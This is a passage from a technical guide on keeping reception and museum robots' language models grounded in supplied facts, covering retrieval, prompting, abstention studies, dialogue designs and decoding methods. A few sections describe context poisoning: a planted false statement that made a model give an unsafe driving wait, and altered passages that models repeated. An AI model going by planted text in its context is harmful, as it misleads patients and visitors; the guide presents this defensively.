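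The last step is *re-ranking*. A re-ranker is a model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. Re-ranking is more accurate than comparing embeddings but much slower, because the model must run once per chunk. The Warsaw system therefore used embeddings to find the 20 closest chunks, re-ranked those, and gave the best three to the language model. Sastre and colleagues had fewer than a hundred chunks, so they could run the re-ranker on all of them, and it consistently gave better results than embeddings.

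Supplying more chunks makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but also adds irrelevant text. Bennani and Moslonka gave a model with 8 billion weights between 500 and 10,000 tokens of context and told it to reply "NONE" if the context was insufficient. It abstained on about 30 percent of questions when given the least text and 11 percent when given the most. Exactly correct answers were most common at about 2,500 tokens. Beyond that point, the model seems to have answered more often without being right more often. The best amount will differ for other models.

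### When the search misses

In Warsaw, the language model received three chunks about the exhibition even when the question was unrelated to it. A judge model rated 440 of the 727 answers as relevant to the exhibition, although far fewer of the questions were. Kucia and colleagues see this as successful grounding, and it may suit an art exhibition. But a made-up story about one of the artists would also count as relevant, and at a hospital, an answer about the café would not help someone who asked about parking.

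If the model keeps strictly to the passages it receives, it will say "I don't know" unnecessarily when the search misses the right one. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, asked a model which team Kaepernick played for. It correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers" without any passages, but said "Not enough information" when given passages from a search that had missed the answer. The model was following its instructions, so the builder would need to fix the search, perhaps by rewriting the stored text in words that visitors use.

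A small model can fail to answer a question even when the search finds the right passage, which is a concern for anyone who wants to run one on the robot itself. Pandey gave models with up to 7 billion weights passages that contained the answer. The largest still answered only 14.6 percent of the questions it couldn't answer on its own. A model half that size did worse with passages than without them under each of three wordings of the instruction.

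These results probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey chose passages by searching for the words of the answer, and a passage can contain "Paris" without answering the question. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used passages that the makers of the question sets had marked as evidence. With these passages, three small models, including the same 7-billion-parameter model, gave exact correct answers to between 53 and 73 percent of fairly easy questions.

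### Answering according to Jodie

With the right facts in the context, the remaining problem is to make the model use them and nothing else. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, had found that phrases like "According to Wikipedia" made models quote more of the Wikipedia text they had seen in training. Addlesee adapted the idea to make models stick to text in the prompt. The new prompt presented the passage as a quotation from an invented person:

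> Jodie W. Jenkins said "[passage]". Answer according to Jodie W. Jenkins. [question]

The first test set was the hospital passage with its 50 questions. The second had another 600-word passage, taken from paywalled financial reports, and 50 questions about it. Addlesee collected all the answers within ten days of the reports' publication, so the models could not have seen them in training. About 70 percent of the questions could be answered with words directly from the passage, and the rest needed some reasoning.

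The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a basic prompt (just the passage and the question) and with the Jodie prompt. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table.

| Model | Hospital, basic | Hospital, Jodie | Finance, basic | Finance, Jodie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 98 | 74 | 82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64 | 82 | 64 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60 | 60 | 68 | 74 |
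| Llama 2 7B | 56 | 84 | 68 | 76 |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 70 | 74 | 46 | 70 |
| Vicuna 13B v1.1 | 46 | 54 | 44 | 64 |
| Dolly 12B | 36 | 42 | 20 | 30 |

Accuracy rose by up to 28 points, and by an average of 10 points on the hospital questions and 14 on the financial ones. Each question is worth two points, so GPT-4 answered two more hospital questions correctly.

Two other prompts tested whether the words "according to" were enough. Both attributed the passage to Jodie but told the model to answer according to a different source. One named Wikipedia, and the other named UnitedHealth for the hospital questions and Bloomberg for the financial ones. Both did worse than the Jodie prompt with every model, and often worse than the basic prompt. Naming the same source in the instruction as in the passage seems to matter.

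In the study's best-known example, the hospital passage stated that patients would be given an aspirin and could not drive because of drowsiness. (Addlesee wrote this for the test, though aspirin is not normally a sedative.) Asked "Will I be ok to drive home?", Llama 2 13B answered no, but added that the patient should wait at least 24 hours. With the UnitedHealth prompt, it gave 8 hours. The passage gave no waiting time, and a patient who trusted the shorter one might have driven too soon. With the Jodie prompt, the model only advised against driving home.

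One answer is weak evidence, though, and the table shows that this model got no more hospital questions right with the Jodie prompt than without it.

The larger problem for a robot builder is that the experiment tested only whether models use information they have. The passages contained the answers to all 100 questions, so the experiment did not test whether models abstain when the answer is missing. Addlesee informally tried a few unanswerable questions. With the Jodie prompt, the models did not answer "What is my age?" or "Where is the radiology department?", but they still answered trivia questions and requests for jokes. The paper gives no figures for these tests and recommends more testing before anyone uses the prompt with the public.

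### What an overlap score can miss

Addlesee also measured how much of each answer came word for word from the passage, using a score that Weller and colleagues had invented, called *QUIP*. To calculate it, a program takes every string of 25 consecutive characters in the answer and checks whether the string appears in the source:

QUIP = (strings in the answer that appear in the source) / (all strings in the answer)

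Weller and colleagues tested the score by comparing text with all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9 percent and a random sample of other documents scored 17 percent, so a low score can come from ordinary phrases that happen to match. They also checked 200 model answers by hand and found hallucinations in about 20 percent of the answers that scored below 50 percent, compared with 6 percent of those that scored above 75 percent.

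Copied text is therefore safer on average, but the score can be badly wrong about a single answer. These examples use the invented hospital's fact sheet.

| Answer | Is it supported? | QUIP |
|---|---|---|
| "The café is open from 9 to 5." | No | 3/5 = 60% |
| "Yes, the café stays open until four o'clock." | Yes | 0/20 = 0% |
| "The lift is to the left of the entrance and takes you up to radiology." | First half only | 15/46 = 33% |

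The wrong closing time gets the highest score because it changes only one character, while the correct paraphrase gets zero. Addlesee's results show the same weakness. On the hospital questions with the Jodie prompt, the older Vicuna model had the highest QUIP score, 81 percent, but answered only 54 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-4 scored 43 percent on QUIP and answered 98 percent correctly. QUIP is useful for measuring how much a model copies, but a builder should not use it to decide whether answers are supported.

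### The same facts as a graph

In the second experiment, Addlesee rewrote the hospital passage as a *knowledge graph*, a set of short statements that each link two things, such as the café and its opening time. Organisations often store information this way because programs can easily update it. The full graph was too long for most of the models, so Addlesee gave them only the relevant quarter, which covered directions, the café, reception or doctors.

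Almost every model did worse with the graph than with plain text. With the Jodie wording, GPT-4 went from 98 to 88 percent correct and Llama 2 7B from 84 to 46 percent. Two of the weaker models got nothing right. The models had this trouble even though a person had already chosen the relevant part of the graph, which a search program might not have done as well.

The models' performance depended partly on how the graph was organised. They did best on the café menu, which was a simple hierarchy. The Llama models did badly on directions, where they had to follow a chain of links from one place to another. Even GPT-4 had trouble with some of the reception questions. To work out whether smoking was allowed in the courtyard, for example, a model had to combine two statements, that the courtyard was outside and that people could smoke outside. Addlesee recommends attaching facts directly to each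 place, even if that means repeating them.

It makes sense to use a database for facts that change, and to have a program turn them into complete sentences for the robot's prompt, such as "You may smoke in the courtyard." Staff can then update each fact in one place, and the model doesn't have to infer how the entries relate to each other.

### Two tests of "answer only from the context"

Two studies from 2026 tested what the Jodie experiment did not, whether models abstain when they are told to.

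Fasolino asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, questions about well-known facts, instructing it to "Answer the question based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if necessary. In one test, the context was three true passages about something else. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7 percent of the same questions correctly when Fasolino removed the passages and told it to use its own knowledge. A reception robot should also abstain when the information it is given doesn't contain the answer, even if its model could answer correctly without it. However, the 147 runs used only 37 different questions, and the passages were clearly off the subject.

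Setiawan's test was larger, with 1,000 questions and three small models, again including Llama 3.1 8B. It was also harder in one respect, because the passages that lacked the answer were still ones that a search program had ranked highly. Setiawan instructed the models in the prompt to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, and they answered at most 1 percent of the questions whose answers were missing.

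Setiawan then changed correct passages so that they supported wrong answers. In a passage about who sang a certain song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The models answered 41.6 percent of the questions, although the test required them to abstain. About 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the answer rate only to 37.8 percent.

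The models behaved in much the same way in both studies, although the results look contradictory. They abstained when the passages contained no answer and often answered when the passages contained a false one. Fasolino found this too. Changing one passage spoiled 35.7 percent of the answers that had been correct, and changing three spoiled 72 percent. As Setiawan points out, the instruction tells the model to judge whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct, and a false passage can be sufficient.

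Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with what the model said from memory. This reduced the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3 percent, but it also rejected about half of the correct answers when the passages were good. It would be even less useful at a hospital, where the model has no memory of the café's hours to compare with its answer.

The operator of a reception robot has to find and remove outdated text, because the model cannot recognize that a brochure is out of date, however the prompt is worded.

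The near-perfect abstention is harder to reconcile with the work of Joren and colleagues and of Wang, Ma and Kumar, whose larger models often answered without enough information. The answer format may explain part of the difference, because Setiawan's software made the model write "answer" or "abstain" first, so declining was always one of two options. Even without an instruction to abstain, the models mostly declined when the answer was missing. The supplied text was also short, at five passages or fewer.

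Sastre and colleagues had a similar result when they made abstention an explicit step. Their prompt gave the model six rules for building an answer from its passages, such as extracting part of a passage or combining two of them. One rule, "NoInfo", was for when the passages didn't help. With Claude 3 Opus, false or partly false answers fell from 30 to 14 out of 135, while the number of useful ones stayed about the same. However, the model has to write out these steps before the robot can speak, which delays its reply.

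Instructing a model to abstain can also stop it from giving correct answers. In Setiawan's study, models given good passages answered 91.7 percent of questions without such an instruction and 79.3 percent with one. Slightly over half of the lost answers had been wrong, but the rest had been correct. Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* recommends giving the model explicit permission to say "I don't know". For long documents, it suggests having the model copy out relevant quotations first, which takes time.

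### A prompt for the invented hospital

The prompt below applies this advice to the two-sentence fact sheet. It is an untested illustration, so a builder would have to try it with the chosen model.

| Text of the prompt | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| You are the reception robot in the entrance hall. You can talk. You cannot move, send messages or call anyone. | Without this, the model has to guess what the robot can do and may offer to call a nurse. |
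| Answer only from the fact sheet and the live facts. Do not add general knowledge, even if it is true. | This rules out remarks like ARI's advice about fasting. |
| Fact sheet: The café is open from 9 to 4. The lift is to the left of the entrance. | The facts are in full sentences under a name that the instructions also use. |
| Live facts: It is 13:20 on Tuesday. Today's café menu is not available. | A program rewrites this line before every answer. |
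| The fact sheet does not say where any department is, including radiology, which floors the lift serves, whether there is parking, or whether the café opens at weekends. | The model can read that these facts are missing and doesn't have to notice it. |
| What visitors say and what you said earlier are not evidence about the hospital. | A visitor may be mistaken about the closing time, and so may the robot's last answer. |
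| If the fact sheet and live facts do not answer the question, say: [fallback reply]. | The builder puts the exact sentence here. |
| Answer in one or two short sentences. Do not add advice. | ARI's directions to the café were fine until it went on to add something. |
| Conversation with this visitor: [earlier questions and answers] | The model needs this to understand "And on Sundays?" |
| According to the fact sheet and live facts: [question] | This repeats the source next to the question, as the Jodie prompt does. |

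If a visitor asks whether the café is still open, the model has to combine the opening hours with the current time, and can say that it is open until four. If the visitor then asks "And on Sundays?", the model can tell from the conversation that the question is about the café, and from the list of missing facts that the robot can't answer it. The robot should give the fallback reply to this question, and also to "Where is radiology?"

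"How do I get up to radiology?" is more difficult. The robot could truthfully say where the lift is, but the visitor would take that to mean that the lift goes to radiology. The prompt doesn't tell the model to answer whatever part of a question it can. That instruction would work well for someone who asks about the café and parking together, but here it would encourage a misleading answer. A builder who adds it should test questions like this one.

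The prompt also forbids jokes and small talk, since neither comes from the fact sheet. An operator who wants them must add an exception, and should state that the exception does not cover health or anything about the hospital.

### Clear the conversation between visitors

The conversation is the only part of the prompt that the public writes. The prompt above includes an instruction not to treat visitors' claims as evidence, but deleting those claims before the next person arrives is safer.

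Addlesee showed how this could cause harm by planting a false statement in the hospital prompt, which made a model give 3 hours as the time to wait before driving. Someone could do the same just by talking to the robot. Addlesee suggests deleting the conversation or resetting the context between users. This also keeps the robot from repeating one patient's private remarks to another and its own mistakes from carrying over. The prompt stays short too, which makes answers faster.

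The difficulty is knowing when one visitor has left and another has arrived. Alter-Ego ends a tour after 120 seconds of silence. That works in a quiet gallery, but at a busy desk the next person may start talking within seconds. The Warsaw system avoided the problem by treating every question separately and keeping no conversation history, which meant that visitors could not ask follow-up questions.

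In the Roosevelt exhibit, cameras and a pressure plate detect when someone steps up to the lectern. The software then moves a marker in the record of the day's conversation, whether or not the last visitor said goodbye. The language model receives only the text after the marker, plus about 90 seconds of the exhibit's recent storytelling so that a newcomer can ask about a story already under way. The software also discards old text when the microphone has been idle for three minutes or the record has grown too long. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the sensors mistake one visitor for another.

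A simpler robot could combine a short timeout with a camera that detects when someone walks away, or have a button for starting a new conversation. Whatever the trigger, the program should delete everything from the last visit, including retrieved passages and any notes the model made about the visitor. It should keep the fact sheet and instructions, and fetch the live facts again.

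## Dialogue designs that limit what the robot can say

A model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. For a firmer limit, a builder can change the software around the model to give it fewer chances to add to the information it is given, or to keep it from writing the robot's words at all. These designs range from the strictest, in which people write every sentence in advance, to the loosest, in which the model composes every answer.

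### Fixed answers chosen by intent matching

The builder lists the things visitors are likely to want, which developers call *intents*, and writes one approved answer for each. They also write several example questions for each intent, such as "When does the café close?" and "Is the café open?" When a visitor speaks, a program finds the example closest to the transcribed question, and the robot reads out the stored answer. If the closest example is too different from the question, the robot gives its fallback reply.

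*KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes a phone assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival that draws tens of millions of people. The assistant matches a pilgrim's question to one of 26 intents by comparing its embedding with those of about 520 example questions in English, Hindi and Marathi, so the pilgrim doesn't have to use the exact words. The team has not yet measured how often it picks the right intent.

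A robot that only gives prewritten answers can't make up a fact, but it can answer the wrong question. If a visitor asks "How do I get up to radiology?", the robot may match this to "Where is the lift?" and give the lift's location. It will also keep giving an old closing time until someone changes the text.

*Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations with Novel Dynamic Routing* (Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed answers, a model that used retrieval, and a combination of the two on 10,000 written customer-support questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average delay.

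| System | Approved answer exists | Approved answer covers part | No approved answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | 93% | 49% | 5% | 0.07 s |
| Retrieval and a model | 91% | 92% | 90% | 0.38 s |
| Combination | 96% | 96% | 93% | 0.18 s |

For questions with an approved answer, fixed answers were as accurate as the model and more than five times as fast. They were of little use for other questions. However, the test probably overstates the model's accuracy. It included no unanswerable questions, because the company's documents contained answers even to those without an approved answer. A program also counted a generated answer as correct if it was 90 percent similar to the reference answer, so it might well accept "open until five" when the correct answer was "open until four".

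The main drawback of this design is that someone has to write the answers and keep them up to date. It also handles follow-up questions badly, because a question like "And on Sundays?" resembles none of the examples.

### A model that selects from approved answers

A language model can do the matching instead. Its prompt contains the conversation and a numbered list of approved answers, ending with "none of these". The model replies with a number, and a program reads out the text for that number. If the model writes anything else, the program uses the fallback reply, so the visitor never hears the model's own words.

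Robots that select actions from a list give some idea of how much this helps. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) compared a language model with keyword matching in 90 spoken trials. The robot acted correctly in 84 trials with the model and 44 with keywords. Both methods handled direct commands well, but only the model recognized "I'm thirsty" as a request to fetch something. When people changed their minds over several turns, the model succeeded in 90 percent of trials and keyword matching in 46.7 percent. The trials used only nine instructions, ten times each, so they covered little of the variety a robot would meet in public.

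The model made its few errors when the wording was ambiguous, choosing options that were plausible but that the robot's rules didn't allow. Similarly, a reception robot asked about radiology could choose the lift's location because that seems more helpful than "none of these".

Choosing from a list limits only the part of the output that comes from the list. The model in *StretchBot* (2026), a robot that guides people through stretching exercises, has to choose an action, such as pointing at a water bottle, but it also writes a supportive remark to accompany the action. A second check covers the format, tone and coherence of the output, but it would not reveal a false claim about how much water a person should drink.

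Zeng (2025), in *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language*, uses the model only to translate. The model turns the user's words into logical statements, a logic program works out the reply, and the model puts that reply into ordinary language. If the program had no statement about radiology, it could not work out where radiology is. The model could still mistranslate the question or add something when it words the reply.

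Every selection requires a call to the model, even though the result is only a number. A long list of answers also requires a search step before the selection, and that step may leave out the right answer.

### A gate that decides whether to answer

A gate is a step that checks whether the robot has the information to answer a question. If it doesn't, the robot gives the fallback reply and the question never reaches the answering model. The simplest gate searches the stored facts and compares the best match's similarity score with a threshold. A better but slower gate prompts a language model to judge whether the fact sheet contains the answer and accepts only yes or no.

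A similarity score measures whether a passage is on the same subject as the question. "Does the lift go to radiology?" is very similar to the sentence about the lift, even though that sentence doesn't answer the question. If the builder raises the threshold to block this question, the gate will also reject answerable questions that visitors have worded unusually.

It also matters where a gate sends the questions it doesn't match. In KumbhDoot, a low retrieval score sends the question to a language model, which is supposed to use only the retrieved records. Pattnayak and colleagues likewise use a language model for questions that match no intent. That makes sense for a company with a large document collection. At the invented hospital, a low score usually means that the two-sentence fact sheet doesn't have the answer, so the same rule would give the model the questions it is most likely to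 answer by making something up.

Their system also adjusts its threshold for using a fixed answer:

new threshold = old threshold + λ × (share of negative ratings − share of positive ratings)

λ sets the size of each adjustment. Positive ratings lower the threshold, so the system uses fixed answers more readily. Relying on ratings is risky for a robot that gives directions, because visitors would rate the answer at the desk, before finding out whether it was right.

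Some recent robots apply the limits at a different stage of the dialogue. In a restaurant experiment, *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), a program sorted each remark to the robot ARI into one of three expected types or a fallback category, and GPT-4 worded the reply. For the robotic guide dog in *From Woofs to Words* (2026), a program checks the model's response after it is written. If the response names no valid location or has the wrong format, the program replaces it with a fixed sentence about the dog's limits. This stops the dog from suggesting a place that isn't on its map, but it can still say something false about a place on the map.

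Abstaining can leave many spoken questions unanswered, which is a problem at a reception desk, where nearly every question is spoken. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a chatbot for cataract patients that replied "I don't know" to 9.3 percent of medical questions and 23.3 percent of logistical ones. It gave that reply to 26.7 percent of questions sent as audio, partly because of transcription and translation problems.

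### Answers built from quoted passages

The robot can also read out stored facts. A search program finds the relevant passage, and ordinary code puts it into a sentence or a short list. The people who write the facts don't need to predict the questions.

KumbhDoot answers many questions this way. Each record includes its source, the area it applies to, when it is valid and whether it has been withdrawn, so code can reject an expired notice. The code combines several records to answer a request such as one for hospitals with emergency care near a certain district.

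The robot can still retrieve the wrong passage, or a correct one that misleads. It also can't draw a simple conclusion unless someone has programmed that conclusion in. If someone asks whether the café is open at noon, the robot can only read out "The café is open from 9 to 4." That answer is good enough, but a long paragraph from an exhibition catalogue would be tedious to listen to.

When a question needs a composed answer, KumbhDoot prompts a language model to write one and cite the system's records. A program then deletes any citation to a record that the system's search did not return. This catches invented references, but a sentence can cite a real record and still misstate it. Sakalkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and have not yet tested the system in a controlled evaluation.

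### Fixed answers with a free model as fallback

*Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild* (Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert, 2025) describes a robot head called Mira that answered visitors' questions at the Deutsches Museum Bonn in the summer of 2024. Mira first tried to match each question to an intent and a stored answer. If that failed, Llama 3, running on a local computer, wrote the reply.

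Llama 3 received the conversation so far and a two-sentence prompt. The prompt stated that a museum visitor was talking to a robot named Mira, and that Mira responded "briefly and precisely, in no more than two sentences". It contained no opening hours, floor plan or exhibit texts, and no instruction to indicate when information was missing.

If a visitor asked where the cloakroom was and the matcher missed the question, Llama 3 had to answer without the museum's facts, even if the database contained the answer. Any location it gave would have been a hallucination, unless the cloakroom had already come up in the conversation. The request for precision may have increased this risk by encouraging a specific answer.

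Built-in knowledge was a reasonable source for general questions about artificial intelligence, which visitors to that exhibition probably asked. But Mira also used it for questions about the building, for which it was less suitable. Schiffmann and colleagues studied visitors' satisfaction, not the accuracy of the answers, so it is unclear how often Mira invented something.

A builder can estimate the risk by multiplying two numbers:

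share of answers with a hallucination = *p* × *h*

Here *p* is the share of questions that reach the free model, and *h* is the share of those to which it gives an unsupported answer. In a hypothetical example, if 20 percent of questions reach the model and it gives an unsupported answer to 60 percent of them, 12 percent of all answers contain a hallucination. Adding stored answers reduces *p*, but *h* may stay high because the remaining questions are the ones nobody prepared for.

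The easiest improvement is to put the full fact sheet in the fallback prompt, with an instruction to abstain when the sheet doesn't contain the answer. The model could then answer questions that the matcher missed but the sheet covers. The conversation history should also mark which earlier replies came from the database, since only those are approved text.

### Free generation from the supplied context

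In the least restrictive design, the model writes every answer from the facts in its prompt. Alter-Ego (the guide in the maritime museum) and Kim (the android head in Stuttgart) work this way.

*FurChat* (Cherakara, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot receptionist for the National Robotarium, a research centre in Edinburgh, that combined free generation with a database. The developers copied text from the centre's website and stored it under intents. When a visitor's question matched an intent, the program added the stored text to GPT-3.5's prompt, along with the robot's personality and the recent conversation, and the model wrote the reply. Mira, by contrast, did not use its model when it found a match.

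When FurChat found no match, it could still chat about anything. In a sample conversation, it describes a healthcare project, tells a joke and recommends the film *I, Robot*. The joke and the recommendation are harmless, but if the program failed to recognise a question about the building, the model would also have to answer it from built-in knowledge, in the same friendly voice. Cherakara and colleagues say that they could not fully prevent hallucinations.

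Free generation handles varied wording and follow-up questions and can draw simple conclusions, but every answer needs checking, and visitors usually wait longer. Heisler and colleagues report that 10 of the 49 people who filled in a questionnaire about Kim complained about its slow replies, although speech recognition and facial animation also took time. In *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), the online model alone added about 2.5 seconds.

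### Two questions in three designs

Suppose visitors to the invented hospital ask "Can I still get a coffee at half past three?" and "Which floor is radiology on?" The fact sheet contains the answer to only the coffee question. The table shows how each design would probably respond; these are not test results.

| Design | Coffee at half past three | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Intent matching with fixed answers | The question matches the café intent, and the robot says "The café is open from 9 to 4." If the match fails, the robot gives the fallback reply, which is a false refusal. | Nothing matches, so the robot gives the fallback reply. If the threshold is too low, it gives the lift's location. |
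| Fixed answers with a fallback model like Mira's | A match produces the same fixed answer. If the match fails, the model doesn't have the café's hours and may say "Yes, until five." | Nothing matches, and the model may say "Radiology is on the first floor." |
| Free generation from the fact sheet | The model compares the times and says "Yes, the café is open until four." | The model should give the fallback reply, but may say "Take the lift on your left to the first floor." |

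Free generation gives the best answer to a question about coffee, but it may also give the most convincing wrong answer to one about radiology. If matching fails, a fallback model that has no facts is the worst choice for either question.

### Why ARI made fewer errors with a looser design

At the Broca hospital in Paris, ARI's developers replaced a design that limited the robot's replies fairly tightly with one that limited them loosely. *A Visually-Aware Conversational Robot Receptionist* (Gunson, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes the older system, which handled check-in, directions, questions about facilities, news, small talk and a quiz. It was a modified version of Alana, in which several specialised programs each propose a reply and another component chooses the output. Some of these programs used scripts and others machine learning (*Sentiment Analysis for Open Domain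 Conversational Agent*, 2021).

In the new system, the model Vicuna-13B wrote all the answers. The developers chose it because it could run on their own hardware, which kept patients' conversations private. In the 100-question test by Addlesee and colleagues, the error rate was 29.2 percent for the old system and 11.5 percent for the new one. Neither percentage is possible if each system answered 100 questions once, but both match a total of 96 questions, with 28 and 11 errors, so the results may exclude a few questions.

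The developers had written or chosen these questions to cover what the old system was supposed to handle, so unfamiliar topics can't explain its higher error rate. More likely, it often failed to recognise a question it had an answer for, and the test counted a missing answer as an error. Results with patients fit this explanation. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) found in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* that failures to understand fell from 47.2 to 17 percent of exchanges, although other parts of the robot had changed too.

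The new design led the model to confidently add information it had not been given, such as advice to fast before an appointment. The 100 questions could reveal some of these additions, but not how often the model would answer a question for which it had no information.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *u* be the share of visitors' questions that are unanswerable, and *h* the share of those that the new system answers anyway. Suppose the old system always admitted its limits when it had no answer. The two systems then make equally many errors when

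0.292 × (1 − *u*) = 0.115 × (1 − *u*) + *h* × *u*

In the small test by Joren and colleagues, models answered between 27 and 50 percent of questions without sufficient context. If *h* is 50 percent, the new system makes more errors than the old one once 26 percent of questions are unanswerable. If *h* is 27 percent, it makes more errors once about 40 percent are unanswerable. Alter-Ego told visitors that it lacked the information for about 31 percent of their questions, so the old system could plausibly have made fewer errors on a realistic mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

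The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a patient who gets no answer can ask someone else, while one who gets a wrong answer may act on it. Addlesee and colleagues expected some hallucinations to remain, so hospital staff ran the sessions and could correct the robot, a safeguard that an unattended robot would lack. The researchers also did not give the robot patients' appointment schedules.

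### Using different designs for different questions

A design that limits a robot's answers too tightly can make the robot pointless. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) mentions a chatbot at a major European art museum that played a historical artist. The museum used retrieval to prevent hallucinations, but the chatbot could then answer so few questions that an art critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless".

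Builders can restrict what the robot says in some parts of a conversation and let a model reply freely in others. The Pepper robot in *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) combined scripted lines with replies from GPT-4, because the researchers wanted flexibility without too much unpredictability. In a hospital, a robot could use approved answers for questions about the building and its services, and an unrestricted model for jokes and quizzes.

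This design works only if the program sorts questions correctly. "Should I eat before my scan?" may match no listed hospital topic and go to the free model as small talk. Medical questions and emergencies therefore need their own intents and fixed replies.

KumbhDoot looks for emergency phrases and answers them with prepared guidance. Sakalkar and colleagues consider this the most serious weakness of their design, because a list of phrases can miss emergencies that are described indirectly or transcribed wrongly. A call for help could also receive a routine reply, because the program looks for a stored answer to a similar question before it checks for an emergency. A builder should put the emergency check first and test it with remarks such as "My husband has gone very quiet." Sakalkar and colleagues also recommend a permanent emergency button, which works without any matching.

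## Training and decoding a model to follow its context

Some operators run the language model on their own computers, as ARI's developers did to keep patients' conversations private. They can then see the score the model gives each possible next word and change how the software picks words (*decoding*). They can also change the model's weights by training it further (*fine-tuning*). Companies that host models for others rarely give customers this much access.

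There seems to be no published account of a public robot that uses the methods below. ARI and Mira both ran on local models, but their builders steered them with prompts. The evidence for these methods comes from written tests, mostly with short factual questions.

### Amplifying the context at each word

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding*. For each word of the answer, the software runs the model once with the supplied information and once without it. It then combines the two scores for every candidate word:

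adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with context − *a* × score without context

The operator chooses *a*, and setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the robot in the invented hospital has so far generated "The café closes at". The scores below are made up.

| Next word | With the sheet | Without it | Adjusted, *a* = 0.5 | Adjusted, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
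| "5" | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.30 | 2.4 |

For "4" at *a* = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "4" rises from 0.45 to 0.61, and at *a* = 1 it reaches 0.75. This happens because including the sheet raised the score for "4" by 1.5 and the score for "5" by only 0.2, and the method amplifies that difference. The robot would now give the right closing time if its software always takes the most probable word, but if the software picks at random according to the probabilities, it would still say "5" 39 percent of the time at *a* = 0.5.

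The method needs no training data, and it helped most with models that had little training in following instructions. On passages altered to contradict what the models had memorised, LLaMA 30B improved from 9.6 to 37.7 percent correct, while FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent. FLAN-T5's accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having already trained on those questions.

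### When it backfires

Later work suggests that the loss on ordinary passages is a general problem. Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested context-aware decoding on six newer open models in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. Scores rose by 7.8 points out of 100 when the passage contradicted the model's memory and fell by 2.1 points when it didn't. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.2 points on ordinary passages. One passage listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", and the question was who played Zooey. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

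This happens because the formula favours words that are unlikely without the passage, and a correct answer the model already knows isn't one of them. Suppose the hospital's model would guess "4" even without the sheet. With the sheet, "4" scores 3.0 and "9", the opening time, scores 2.0. Without it, they score 2.5 and −1.0. At *a* = 0.5 the adjusted scores are 3.25 for "4" and 3.5 for "9", so the robot wrongly says the café closes at nine.

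The method also does little when information is missing from the sheet. If the sheet has no bearing on the next word, the scores with and without it are the same and the formula leaves the score unchanged, so a model that tends to put radiology on the second floor will still do so.

Several later methods try to avoid the damage. *CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed strength corrects too much when the passage and the model agree and too little when they differ subtly. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a move towards methods that adjust the strength at each word. AdaCAD, for example, sets the strength according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

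Lee and colleagues amplify the effect of the instruction as well as that of the passage. Their software runs the model with the real prompt, with an instruction to ignore the passage, and with an unrelated passage. It then separately amplifies the differences between the first output and each of the other two. When the passage lacked the answer and the prompt told the model to reply "unknown", the share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1 to 50.0 percent, and the model still answered the other half of the questions.

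*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to avoid changing good answers. The model first answers normally. If the answer's words appear in the passage, the software keeps the answer. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements, generated with the context's influence amplified. On ordinary passages, the method made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong.

The two papers used the same six models and tasks, so their results can go in one table. Changes from ordinary decoding are in points.

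| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 times |
| Adjustable strength (AdaCAD) | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.18 times |
| Separate amplification of instruction and passage | +7.2 | +0.8 | 3.1 times |
| Accept or repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 times |

Context-aware decoding added only 18 percent to the text processed because the second prompt left out the long passage. If a robot's second prompt keeps the instructions and the conversation and drops only a two-sentence sheet, the model will process nearly twice as much text as in ordinary decoding. The effect on delay depends on the hardware. Amplifying the instruction and the passage separately took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding, even though the software ran the three prompts in parallel.

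The accept-or-repair method has the best scores, but its check is crude for a talking robot. It would accept "9" as a closing time just because "9" appears on the hospital's sheet. If no replacement passes the check, the software still returns an answer, so a hospital would have to change that step to give the fallback reply instead.

### Training on what the model knows, and on what it is given

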